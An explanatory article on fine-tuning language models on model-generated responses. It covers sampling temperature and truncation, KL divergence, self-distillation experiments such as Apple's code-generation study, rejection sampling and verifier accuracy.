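# Fine-tuning language models on responses written by themselves or by other models

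## What does training on generated responses involve?

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers first train the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which is called pre-training. They then train it on prompts paired with responses, so that it answers questions instead of continuing documents. This second step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People once wrote most of the responses, but models now usually write them. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Lambert judges that generated text has "largely won" for this kind of data.

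The model that writes a response is the generator, the response is the target, and the model being trained is the target model. When the goal is to pass on a skill, the generator is called the teacher and the target model is called the student. The choice of generator affects how accurate the trained model is, how well it reasons, and how much of its earlier ability it keeps.

### Sampling and the training loss

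To produce a response, a program draws one token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The larger models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models, assign probabilities to about 250,000 tokens at every step.

Two settings, temperature and truncation, change how the generator samples each token. Temperature raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, while a temperature of 0.5 turns them into roughly 0.88, 0.12 and 0.003. Truncation removes unlikely tokens. A common form, top-p, keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches p. With p at 0.95, the third token in the original example is removed and the other two rise to 0.73 and 0.27. Text generated with truncation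 therefore lacks some of the rare tokens that the generator's raw probabilities allow. *K2-Horizon* evaluates most of its models at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95.

SFT runs in the other direction: the text is fixed and the probabilities move. For a prompt *x* and a target with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₜ, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where π_θ is the target model and *y*₍<t₎ stands for the target's earlier tokens. Each term is the surprisal of one token, so the loss is the total surprisal of the response. If the model gives three target tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01, their surprisals (with natural logarithms) are 0.11, 0.69 and 4.61. The last token alone supplies 85% of the loss.

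The least likely token also gets the strongest push. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) write the gradient for any token's raw score as the model's probability minus the target probability in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*. The target probability is 1 for the token in the text and 0 for all others, so the upward push on the three tokens is 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99. SFT mostly changes a model where the target differs from what the model would have written, so it matters who wrote the text. The loss does not include prompt tokens.

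### One prompt through the pipeline

Suppose the prompt is "How many days are there from 3 March to 20 May?" and the generator outputs "Mar 28 + Apr 30 + May 20 = 78". The developer can keep the answer, change it or drop it.

Developers can train a model on all the generated responses without filtering them. *K2-Horizon* fine-tuned its largest model for 280 billion tokens on trajectories (records of a model's text and actions during a task) without checking whether they ended correctly. The team limited the data to correct trajectories only in the last 50 billion tokens, as the learning rate fell.

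More often, a verifier determines which responses are kept. In *ActICL* (2026), a method for training models to learn from examples in their prompts, each model generates its own candidates, and 4,000 that earn the full score are kept, with at most two per query. *MatVerse* (2026), which describes a model for materials science, has a teacher model write ten solutions to each synthetic problem and discards problems found to be ambiguous or unstable. Responses can also be filtered by length. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two NVIDIA models, excludes reasoning responses shorter than 5,000 tokens.

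The remaining option is to change the response. *MatVerse* gives a teacher an example whose answer is already verified and has it write the intermediate reasoning. For the date question, the teacher would be given 78 and asked to write out all the steps. The result shows how to get to 78, but it is not evidence that the teacher could have got there unaided. The target model then trains on the responses that remain after these choices, using the loss above.

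The generator can be the target model itself, an earlier copy of it, another model from the same family, or an unrelated model. It can also be stronger or weaker than the target model, regardless of how closely the two are related. NVIDIA's SFT data for mathematics and science came from Kimi K3, a larger model from another company. Later in the same project, the teachers were specialist models that all branched from one checkpoint of the student. A weaker generator is cheaper to run, so the same budget buys more attempts per prompt.

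### What the target contains and who wrote the text

An ordinary SFT target is hard, meaning that one token at each position gets probability 1. A soft target keeps the teacher's whole distribution. After "Apr", a hard target might give probability 1 to "30", while a soft one might give 0.96 to "30", 0.03 to "has" and 0.01 to all other tokens combined. Soft targets carry more information per token, but they require the teacher's probabilities and usually a vocabulary that teacher and student share. Companies that sell access to a model often return only text, which limits outsiders to hard targets.

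Even with full access to the teacher model, training on its probabilities takes considerable computing resources. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes how the developers of DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese open-weight model, used probabilities over the entire vocabulary by caching the teacher's last internal states and rebuilding the probabilities from them when needed.

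A response is on-policy if the current version of the target model wrote it, and off-policy otherwise. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) applies this strictly, so a response that the target model wrote last week is off-policy if training has continued since. The survey also distinguishes off-policy from offline, which only means that the set of responses is fixed. The 4,000 examples in *ActICL* are on-policy at the first update and become slightly less so with each later one.

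Within each setting, the experiments in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) vary only whether the student or a frozen teacher generates the text.

The usual argument for on-policy text is that it keeps mistakes from accumulating as quickly. With off-policy text, the model trains only on continuing another writer's partial responses, but in use it has to continue its own. Song and Zheng cite a 2011 result from imitation learning that if a learner errs at a rate ε on the expert's path, its worst-case total error over *T* steps can grow as ε*T*². Supervision on the learner's own path brings this closer to ε*T*, provided the expert can recover from the learner's errors. Lambert treats this as more of an analogy for language models, because their losses compare distributions rather than count wrong actions. That seems right, partly because a response can take an unusual turn without leading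 to a wrong answer.

### Two directions of KL divergence

To compare teacher and student probabilities, one needs a measure of distance between distributions. The standard choice is KL divergence,

$$D(P \parallel Q) = \sum_k P(k)\,\log\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}$$

and it is not symmetric. With the teacher as *P* it is forward KL, with the student as *P* reverse KL. Let the vocabulary have two tokens, A and B, and let the teacher give each 0.5.

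| Student's probabilities (A, B) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |

As the student's probability for B shrinks toward zero, forward KL grows without limit, while reverse KL approaches only about 0.69. Forward KL therefore heavily penalises a student that gives very low probability to a token the teacher often produces. If the models swap roles, their forward and reverse KL values swap too. A student with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 has a reverse KL of 1.61 against a teacher with 0.99 and 0.01, because half of the student's output is a token the teacher almost never produces.

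Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on generated text minimizes the forward KL divergence between teacher and student. Lambert derives this by showing that the expected loss over the teacher's samples equals the forward KL plus the teacher's entropy, which does not depend on the student. The teacher here is the distribution of responses left after temperature, truncation and filtering, which can differ considerably from the raw model's distribution.

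On-policy distillation, in which the student writes responses and the teacher scores each token, often uses reverse KL. Lambert presents the direction of the KL divergence as a consequence of which model does the sampling, which is true when the estimate uses only the sampled token at each position. With the full distributions at each position, a developer can compute either direction on text from any source, and Song and Zheng list methods that use forward KL on the student's own responses.

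### Four properties of a target

People call a training answer "good" for at least four reasons. It may be correct. The target model may already know its content. Its wording may be familiar to the model, meaning low in surprisal. And training on it may improve the model's performance on new prompts.

Suppose the earlier answer, "Mar 28 + Apr 30 + May 20 = 78", is used to train a target model that knows the length of every month, normally writes in full sentences, and gets such sums wrong about half the time. The answer is correct and contains only facts the model knows, but the wording is unfamiliar, since this model would hardly ever open with "Mar 28 +". The answer still teaches the model something new, a layout that makes the sum hard to get wrong.

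A small edit to a response can change one property without changing others. Changing 78 to 79 makes the answer wrong but its style no more unusual. Rewriting it as "There are 28 days left in March" lowers the surprisal and keeps the arithmetic the same. A model that already solves all such sums would learn only a habit of abbreviation from the original. If we add a true remark that 20 May is the birthday of some obscure composer, the answer is still correct and most of its words are ordinary, but the target model knows nothing about the composer. This knowledge mismatch can lead to hallucination.

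Each property also needs its own test. A verifier checks correctness. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) tests knowledge by asking the model each question several times, with different worked examples in the prompt. A fact counts as highly known if the model is right every time and unknown if it is never right. Surprisal measures familiarity. Only a comparison of the model before and after training shows whether it learned anything.

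Surprisal takes only one pass through the model to compute, but it can't replace the rest, because "Mar" and the composer's name would both score high. Xie and colleagues similarly note that a single token's low probability may mean either that the target is doubtful or that it supplies the missing knowledge the training is meant to teach.

### From translation to current practice

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, set out the basic recipe for machine translation, in which a trained large model translates the training sentences and a small model is trained on those translations. From English to German, their small model scored 14.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, when trained on human text. Adding soft targets on that text raised the score to 15.4, and training on the large model's own translations raised it to 18.9. By 2023 the recipe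 was also used for chatbots, and open models such as Alpaca and Vicuna were trained on the outputs of OpenAI's systems. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, built similar models on up to 150 million tokens of data. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better, but the 13-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 20 to 15, against ChatGPT's 31. The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, they did the same 81% of the time, up from 13% before. Training on a narrow dataset of 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the style of the test raised the score to 27, so the finding concerns broad imitation with little data.

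The amount of training data has since grown greatly. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* was trained on 330 billion tokens during SFT, about two thousand times the 2023 maximum. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 were the main generators. Students still pick up their teachers' style. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), their reasoning was about as long as their teachers', and the strongest teacher produced the weakest student. Laboratories also combine other models' responses with the student's own. NVIDIA's larger model in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* first trained on outside models' responses, then underwent reinforcement learning (training on scored attempts), and finally wrote its own responses while specialist teachers scored every token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) likewise reports merging separately trained experts in mathematics, coding and other fields into one student by on-policy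 distillation with reverse KL. *K2-Horizon* instead merges its specialists' weights directly.

### Three things called self-distillation

Self-distillation is of interest partly because a laboratory with the strongest available model has no stronger model to use as a teacher. The term refers to three procedures.

A model can be trained on its own samples. The model answers prompts, the developer usually filters the answers, and the model is then trained on them with ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) places rejection sampling, which keeps only high-scoring samples, within this older tradition of self-training. The targets are hard, meaning that each is a single token rather than a probability distribution, and any new information has to come from how the samples are selected.

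Another approach trains the model to match its own predictions when shown extra information. The model first answers a prompt unaided. A copy then receives the same prompt with extra information, such as a worked solution or an error message, and gives its probabilities for each token of the existing answer. Training moves the unaided model toward those probabilities. Lambert describes a case from Cursor, a maker of programming tools. A judge finds a known kind of bug in the model's work and inserts a hint, and the model is trained toward the continuation it gives with the hint. The method requires a model that can use the hint. In one comparison that Song and Zheng report, the smallest model did worse with this method than with plain SFT.

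The third is staying close to an earlier copy, and here the training text can come from anywhere. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tune on questions and answers drawn from Wikipedia, using the loss

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{distill}}$$

where the first term is the SFT loss and the second is the KL divergence from a frozen copy's predictions to the current model's, averaged over token positions. The copy teaches nothing new. It limits how far the model drifts, and so limits forgetting. The "self-anchor" in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* does the same job on the student's own responses: in the first round of distillation, 5% of prompts go to a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint. At the first update the copy and the student are identical and the signal is zero, so it begins to act only once the other teachers have moved the student away.

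## How can a model improve from its own unchecked responses?

Fine-tuning a model on its own responses changes nothing on average if the responses are sampled at temperature 1 and all kept unaltered, because no other distribution predicts a model's samples better than the model's own. In April 2026, however, a team at Apple fine-tuned six models on their own answers to programming problems without checking whether any answer was right, and all six then solved more problems. The way the team sampled the answers made this improvement possible.

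### Why unaltered samples cancel out

Take one position in a response, and let *p*(*v*) be the probability the model gives to token *v*. Supervised fine-tuning follows the gradient of log *p*(*v*) for whichever token appears in the text. If the model itself drew that token, the average gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}\left[\nabla \log p(v)\right] = \sum_v p(v)\,\frac{\nabla p(v)}{p(v)} = \nabla \sum_v p(v) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

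When a model trains on unfiltered samples from its current distribution, the expected gradient of the loss is zero. The gradient of a token's log-probability has the token's probability in its denominator, which cancels the probability of drawing that token. This leaves the gradient of the sum of the probabilities, which is zero because they sum to 1 whatever the model's parameters are. The same argument applies to whole responses. The loss itself equals the entropy of the model's distribution (its average surprisal on its own samples), the lowest value any predictor could reach.

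As in the earlier three-token example, a token in the training text pushes its own raw score, or logit, up by 1 minus its probability, and it pushes the other logits down by theirs. If the training tokens come from a distribution *q*, the average push on the logit of token *v* is

$$q(v) - p(v)$$

Suppose the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities *p* = (0.7, 0.3). In unaltered samples, the first token appears 70% of the time, and training pushes it up by 0.3 each time. The other 30% of the time, training pushes it down by 0.7, so the average push is 0.21 − 0.21 = 0. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which gives *q* ≈ (0.845, 0.155) and an average push of about 0.145 towards the first token. At temperature 2, *q* is about (0.604, 0.396), and the push is about 0.096 towards the second token. If the samples come from a frozen copy of the model,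 the push shrinks as training moves *p* towards *q*, and stops when they match. If the developer instead draws new samples from the updated model after each round, the target *q* moves too.

Truncation also makes *q* differ from *p*, because it sets the probabilities of the removed tokens to zero and raises the rest. A filter does too if it passes responses that begin with one token more often than those that begin with another. Extra text in the prompt, such as a hint, has the same effect if the developer removes it before training. A finite sample also differs from *p* by chance. In ten draws from (0.7, 0.3), the first token's share typically differs from 0.7 by about 0.145, as much as the shift caused by temperature 0.5. In 10,000 draws, the typical difference is 0.005. These chance differences have no consistent direction, so they mostly add noise.

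Temperature and truncation use only the probabilities the model already assigns, so they add no information about which answers are right. They can help only if those probabilities are a useful guide to quality in a way that ordinary sampling doesn't exploit.

### Apple's experiment

In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained models on their own samples, a method they call simple self-distillation. They had each model write one solution to each of 10,168 competitive-programming problems. They removed empty responses and one-line stubs but did not run any of the programs. They then trained each model on its own remaining solutions with the usual SFT loss.

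They sampled most of the models at a temperature above 1. For all but one model, they kept only the 20 most probable tokens at each step and then applied top-p. The main test was LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 contest problems, with ten attempts at each. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The "thinking" models in the table write out long reasoning before they answer.

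| Model | Sampling temperature | pass@1, before → after | pass@5 on hard problems, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 1.6 | 42.4% → 55.3% | 31.1% → 54.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.6 | 34.0% → 41.5% | 16.5% → 34.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.2 | 69.1% → 74.4% | 73.7% → 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.8 | 12.7% → 16.2% | 0.8% → 3.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1.1 | 54.5% → 57.8% | 45.8% → 53.1% |
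| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 1.2 | 66.1% → 68.2% | 59.7% → 65.8% |

The smaller gains need caution because, with 131 problems, 2.1 points is fewer than three problems. The team also searched over temperatures on this benchmark, so the older LiveCodeBench v5, with 374 problems, is a useful second check. On v5, Qwen3-30B-Instruct gained 8.5 points and Qwen3-4B-Instruct 11.4, but Llama and Qwen3-30B-Thinking gained only 0.8 each, and GPT-OSS lost 1.3 points at pass@5. The evidence for improvement is strong for the two Qwen instruct models but weak for Llama and the larger thinking model. Part of this difference may come from the amount of training, since the instruct models trained for 2,500 steps and the thinking models for 300.

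Zhang and colleagues varied the temperature of the untrained Qwen3-30B-Instruct to check whether poor settings explained its lower score. Its pass@1 only moved between 41.3% and 43.5%, and the trained model beat the best of these settings by 11.8 points. The margin was 5.8 points for the smaller instruct model, and 2.2 and 1.1 points for the two thinking models.

### Locks and forks

The paper's explanation starts from a distinction between two kinds of position in a program, which it calls locks and forks. At a lock, such as the position after "if n ==", usually only one value is correct, though the model still gives some probability to wrong ones. The start of a function body is a fork, because a loop, a recursive call or a new data structure might all lead to a working program.

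No single temperature works well at both locks, where only one token is right, and forks, where several are plausible. A low temperature makes errors at locks rare, but it also makes the model take its most likely branch at nearly every fork. A high temperature adds variety at forks but makes wrong tokens more likely at locks.

Training on truncated samples can affect the two differently, because top-p keeps as many tokens as it takes to reach its threshold. The table applies the sampling settings used for Qwen3-30B-Instruct, temperature 1.6 and top-p 0.8, to two invented positions.

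| Position | Model's probabilities *p* | Target *q* | Push *q* − *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 1, 0, 0 | +0.050, −0.030, −0.020 |
| Fork | 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.455, 0.331, 0.214, 0 | −0.045, +0.031, +0.064, −0.050 |

At the lock, the high temperature lowers the top token's probability to 0.83. This still exceeds the truncation threshold of 0.8, so truncation removes every other token and the model learns to choose the top one with certainty. At the fork, the same rule keeps three tokens and removes the least likely one. The top token loses a little probability while the second and third gain some, so the model learns a more even distribution over these three.

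The loss can be split up to show these effects separately. With training temperature *T*, the loss at one position is

$$L = -\log K + (1-T)\,H_{1/T} + T\,D(q \parallel p_T) + \text{constant}$$

*K* is the total probability that the model being trained gives to the tokens kept by truncation, so the first term falls as probability moves away from the discarded tokens. *H* is the Rényi entropy, a generalisation of ordinary entropy, of the model's distribution among the kept tokens. When *T* is above 1, the coefficient of *H* is negative, so flattening that distribution lowers the loss. When *T* is below 1, sharpening it does. The last term is the KL divergence from the target to the model's distribution over the kept tokens at temperature *T*, and it keeps their relative probabilities close to those of the original model. With *T* at 1 and no truncation, the first two terms vanish and the third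 starts at its minimum, so the gradient is again zero at the start of training.

A discarded token has a target probability of zero, so the push on its logit is −*p*. That push weakens as the token becomes less likely but never reaches zero.

### Does the explanation fit?

Zhang and colleagues first test the idea in a small simulation with a vocabulary of 16 tokens. To succeed, the model must choose one of two good branches at the start, then the right token at a fork and at each of three locks. The right token has a probability of 75% at each lock but only 14.8% at the fork, where a wrong token has 28.0%. They compute the success rate exactly by multiplying the probabilities of the right choices. The original model did best at temperature 0.64, where it succeeded 8.3% of the time. After training on truncated samples, it did best at temperature 2.09, where it succeeded 13.8% of the time.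 At these best temperatures, the probability of the right token at the fork was 17.8% before training and 22.9% after.

The simulation shows that the mechanism can work, but its numbers are assumed. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the model's most likely token leads to failure, both at the start and at the fork. Flattening a fork moves probability from the most likely token to the alternatives, so it raises the success rate of a single attempt (pass@1) only if those alternatives succeed more often on average. If the most likely token were usually right, more variety might still raise pass@5 but would lower pass@1. The simulation assumes that the model gives good alternatives too little probability, and whether real models do so has to be tested empirically.

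Measurements on Qwen3-30B-Instruct are consistent with this account but don't prove it. After training, the model put more of its probability on the top few tokens. But at higher evaluation temperatures, more tokens survived truncation than in the original model, and the entropy among the remaining tokens rose much more. Truncation often left the original model with only one token, and temperature has no effect when there is no other token to choose. This explains why tuning the original model's temperature made so little difference.

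Training and evaluation temperatures should also multiply. Raising probabilities to the power 1/*a* and then to 1/*b* is the same as raising them to 1/(*ab*), so a model that has perfectly learned samples drawn at temperature 1.5 and then runs at 0.8 should behave like the original at 1.2. In a sweep without truncation during sampling, a curve based on this product accounted for 75% of the variation in pass@1, which peaked when the product was near 1.2. The best run with truncation sampled at temperature 2.0 from the ten most likely tokens and scored 49.7%, above every run without truncation. These runs were shorter than the main one.

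### Training on gibberish

If the model improved by imitating good programs, training it on bad ones should remove the benefit. To test this, the team sampled responses from Qwen3-30B-Instruct at temperature 2.0 without truncation, and about 62% of them contained no extractable code. The sample printed in the paper begins with twelve lines of sensible Python, followed by fragments of several languages. The final training loss was 11.29 per token. Uniform guessing among 150,000 tokens would give about 11.9, so much of the text was close to noise.

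The trained model still reached 48.1% at pass@1 and 64.0% at pass@5, compared with 42.4% and 53.5% for the original. These are the best results from 100 combinations of checkpoint and evaluation temperature, so they somewhat overstate the gain, but 62 of the 100 beat the original's pass@1, and neighbouring settings scored within a point or two of the best. The gain vanished at high evaluation temperatures. At 1.3 the model scored below the original, presumably because training had not removed the unlikely tokens and truncation at evaluation could no longer exclude them.

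So the improvement cannot have come mainly from the correctness of the sampled programs. Most of it probably came from the first part of each response, since a model in normal use never has to continue a response that has turned into gibberish.

The result fits the multiplication rule less well. The best evaluation temperature was 0.9, which gives a product of 1.8, far above the sweep's peak at 1.2.

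### Could a better decoder do the same?

Zhang and colleagues argue that no choice of decoding settings could reproduce the effect of training. They prove that applying temperature, top-k (keeping the k most probable tokens) and top-p once each, in any order, always keeps the most probable tokens down to some cut-off and scales all the log-ratios between their probabilities by one factor. Such a decoder can't keep the fourth most probable token without the third, or flatten the distribution over some of the remaining tokens while sharpening it over others.

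However, the proof does not cover a decoder that applies temperature and truncation twice. In the paper's idealised theory, a perfectly trained model reproduces the original model's distribution after the training temperature and truncation. A program could compute that distribution from the untrained model at every step, then apply the evaluation temperature and truncation. Its output would be statistically the same as the trained model's, with no training.

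Either a two-step decoder could achieve a good part of the 13-point gain, or the trained model differs from its target in some helpful way. The second is quite possible, because the model was trained on only one sample for each of about 10,000 problems and had to generalise from them, so it could not learn the exact target at every position. The gibberish experiment is weak evidence for this. According to the theory, if training uses no truncation, the untrained model at temperature 1.8 should do as well as the trained one did at 0.9, given the same truncation at evaluation. The trained model scored 48.1%, and the best score in the untrained model's sweep was 43.5%. But the recommended truncation for the untrained model was tighter than in the gibberish test, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Running the two-step decoder on the untrained model would settle most of the question.

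### Was the ability already there?

The training data didn't mark which answers were right, so the model could not learn from it which algorithms work. The scores suggest that it became more likely to produce solutions it could already write. The trained Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved 33.6% of hard problems in one attempt, slightly more than the 31.1% that the original solved in five.

Small changes at each position can add up to a gain of this size. If every token in a 1,000-token program has a 0.1% chance of being a fatal error, 37% of programs will contain no such error. Halving that chance raises the share to 61%.

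Still, pass@5 on hard problems also rose, to 54.1%, so the trained model now solves many problems in five attempts that the original missed in five. Ten samples per problem are too few to tell whether the original would have solved them in a hundred attempts or never. Llama's pass@1 on hard problems rose only from 0% to 1.6%, which suggests that this method brings out little in a model that almost never writes a correct solution.

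### Results from other groups

Other groups report mixed results, and several used settings that differ substantially under the theory. *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on its own unfiltered samples, and the model's scores fell on both versions of LiveCodeBench. The samples were drawn at temperature 0.8, which sharpens the distribution among the kept tokens, whereas the Apple team sampled its Qwen models at 1.1 to 1.6. That may explain the different results, although Llama improved at 0.8.

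Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing the zero-gradient case in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*. They used simple self-distillation as a baseline for a model that repairs real software, sampling two attempts at each of 767 tasks at temperature 1 with no truncation. In theory, the average gradient under these settings is zero. Qwen3.5-4B went from 44.2% to 47.0% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a difference of 14 tasks. One run at this level has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the change may well be due to chance.

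Light and colleagues' own method is harder to explain with the *q* − *p* formula. After each attempt, the model sees the test results and writes an explanation of what went right or wrong. It then trains on the explanation alone, with the attempt and the test results still in the prompt. After 20 updates, it solved 49.2% of the tasks. The prompt is the same when the model writes the explanation and when it trains on it, so the test results cannot push the model in any direction on average, whatever they contain. The main remaining explanations are the sampling temperature of 0.9, the removal of empty and overlong outputs, and chance. Light and colleagues report that the entropy of the explanations fell during training, as expected with a temperature below 1.

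Two further studies isolate the effect of temperature by using soft targets, which avoid the noise of single samples. In *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which covers code and mathematics, a student learned from a frozen copy of itself at temperature 0.8. Its average score rose by 1.77 points, with a confidence interval of 0.35 to 3.29. Using a later checkpoint of the same model as the teacher produced a gain of 6.94 points. Sharpening alone helped a little, but it also made the student repeat itself, and by the end of training repeated lines made up 14% of its tokens.

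In *Internalize the Temperature*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to vary their answers more, because reinforcement learning on mathematics had left them with very little variety. Each model learned to match its own predictions at temperature 1.2, with no extra information in the prompt and no truncation. In a smaller model that they examined closely, the ten most probable tokens at each position stayed almost the same. Entropy rose from below 0.08 to above 0.12, but accuracy stayed about level, as one would expect if temperature without truncation changes only how freely a model samples. After further reinforcement learning, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 36.6% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.3% with standard reinforcement learning and 35.9% when Yang and colleagues only raised the sampling temperature.

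*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) found that when self-distillation gave the model extra information, the gains did not carry over to new coding problems.

The Apple team also tested its trained models outside competitive programming. The two 30-billion-parameter models stayed within about two points of their earlier scores on mathematics, general coding and general knowledge. Smaller models fared worse. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3% to 55.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 47.5% to 31.7% on a test of shell scripting. Llama fell from 4.7% to 0.3% on the same AIME, partly because it often wrote a block of code instead of a number.

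## How much does checking the responses first help?

A verifier adds information about which answers are right, which unchecked samples lack. In recent experiments, fine-tuning on checked responses has improved on the starting model by anywhere from almost nothing to about eight percentage points. The gain depends on how accurate the verifier is, how often the developer draws new samples, and which problems have responses that pass the check.

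### The rejection-sampling loop

In rejection sampling, the model writes several responses to each prompt and a verifier accepts or rejects each one. The developer fine-tunes the model on the accepted responses with the ordinary SFT loss. The improved model can then write the responses for another round.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied an early version of this loop to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They showed the model a few worked examples so that it would write out its reasoning, and kept the reasoning for training whenever the final answer matched the answer key. If the model got a question wrong, they gave it the right answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led there, and removed the hint before training. They restarted each round of training from the original model to limit overfitting. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test with five options per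 question, rose from 36.6% to 72.5%. The same model reached 60.0% when trained to answer without reasoning.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, scaled the loop up to Google's PaLM 2 models and called it ReST-EM. They sampled 32 solutions per mathematics problem and 64 per programming problem, and test accuracy rose by about six points in each subject. In mathematics, three rounds reached 41.9%, while a single round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%, so new samples from the improved model helped more than extra samples from the old one. In programming, the second round lowered the score, probably because the model overfitted to the small set of 2,342 training problems. Singh and colleagues also compared training on human-written solutions with training on the model's own, using one solution for each of about 5,000 problems, and the model's own worked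 better.

By 2024 the loop was a standard part of post-training. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta sampled 10 to 30 responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest score from a reward model, a network trained on human preferences. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a recent version, used to train a model for agents in the physical world. A copy of the model that had already undergone reinforcement learning wrote four responses per query, and about a million examples passed the filters. The developers then trained a new model on these examples, starting from the pre-trained checkpoint.

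### Why this is a policy-gradient step

Give each response *y* a reward *r*(*y*) of 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not. The expected reward is then the acceptance rate *a*, and its gradient is

$$\nabla a = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = a\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\mid r(y)=1\right]$$

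The middle expression is the policy gradient, the basic update of reinforcement learning. Rejected responses have zero reward, so they contribute nothing to it, leaving the average SFT update on accepted responses, scaled by the acceptance rate. Zelikman and colleagues give this derivation for STaR, but STaR only approximates the policy gradient because it uses the model's most likely response instead of random samples.

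The average of ∇ log π over all samples, accepted and rejected, is zero, as it was for the unfiltered samples in the previous section. The gradient from raising the probability of accepted responses therefore equals, on average, the gradient from lowering the probability of rejected ones, so discarding the rejected ones does not change the average direction of the first update. This holds only while the samples come from the current model, which is no longer true after many updates on the same set.

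*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) measured how much training on stale samples hurts performance on a synthetic counting task with Qwen3-4B-Base. It compared this with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores each response against the average of its group and draws new samples at every step. All the methods in the table trained on the same 73 prompts with the same verifier.

| Method | Times the training samples were drawn | Accuracy on new problems |
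|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 67.3% |
| One round of rejection sampling | 1 | 66.9% |
| Three rounds | 3 | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 300 | 77.8% |

Three rounds closed about 30% of the gap between one round and GRPO. Fresher samples may not explain the rest, because GRPO also keeps learning from failures. The one-round result is worse than ReST-EM's six-point gain, but Chaudhry used at most 100 prompts, while Singh and colleagues used thousands. When Chaudhry sampled at temperature 1 instead of always taking the most likely token, one round did raise accuracy, from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%. However, rewarding the model for stating a final answer, right or wrong, raised it to 60.3%, so the model may mostly have learned to finish its responses properly.

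If the model learned the accepted set perfectly, each accepted response would become 1/*a* times as likely as before. A response the model would never write would still have zero probability. Filtering should therefore make a model more reliable without greatly widening the range of problems it can solve. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), which trains models on several different solutions they wrote for each programming task, compares training with and without a correctness filter. The filter raised pass@1 on all three benchmarks but had little effect on the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts.

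### How accurate does the verifier have to be?

Suppose a generator is right 40% of the time, and its verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 responses, the verifier keeps 320 of the 400 right ones and 180 of the 600 wrong ones. That leaves 500 responses, 64% of which are right.

The check multiplies the odds that a response is right by the ratio of the two acceptance rates, which here is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. A stricter verifier that accepts 40% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones has the same ratio, so 64% of the responses it keeps are also right, but it keeps half as many. Requiring two acceptances would raise the share to about 83% if the verifier's errors were independent, but would change nothing if it made the same mistakes each time.

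An answer key makes few errors about the final answer but checks nothing else. A test suite can pass a wrong program if the tests miss the bug. Even formal proof can accept a program that doesn't do the intended job, if the specification is weak. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses Dafny, a language whose checker proves that a program meets a written specification. Before training, the paper therefore used another model to rate how faithful each specification was, and filtered the tasks.

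Without an answer key or tests, a developer can sample several answers and treat the most common one as correct. Zelikman and colleagues suggested this in 2022, and Huang and colleagues did it the same year for one round on simple mathematics, according to Singh and colleagues. Majority voting amplifies whichever answer the model already prefers, much as a low temperature does for single tokens. With two possible answers and five independent votes, the majority is right about 68% of the time if the model is right 60% of the time, but only about 32% of the time if the model is right 40% of the time.

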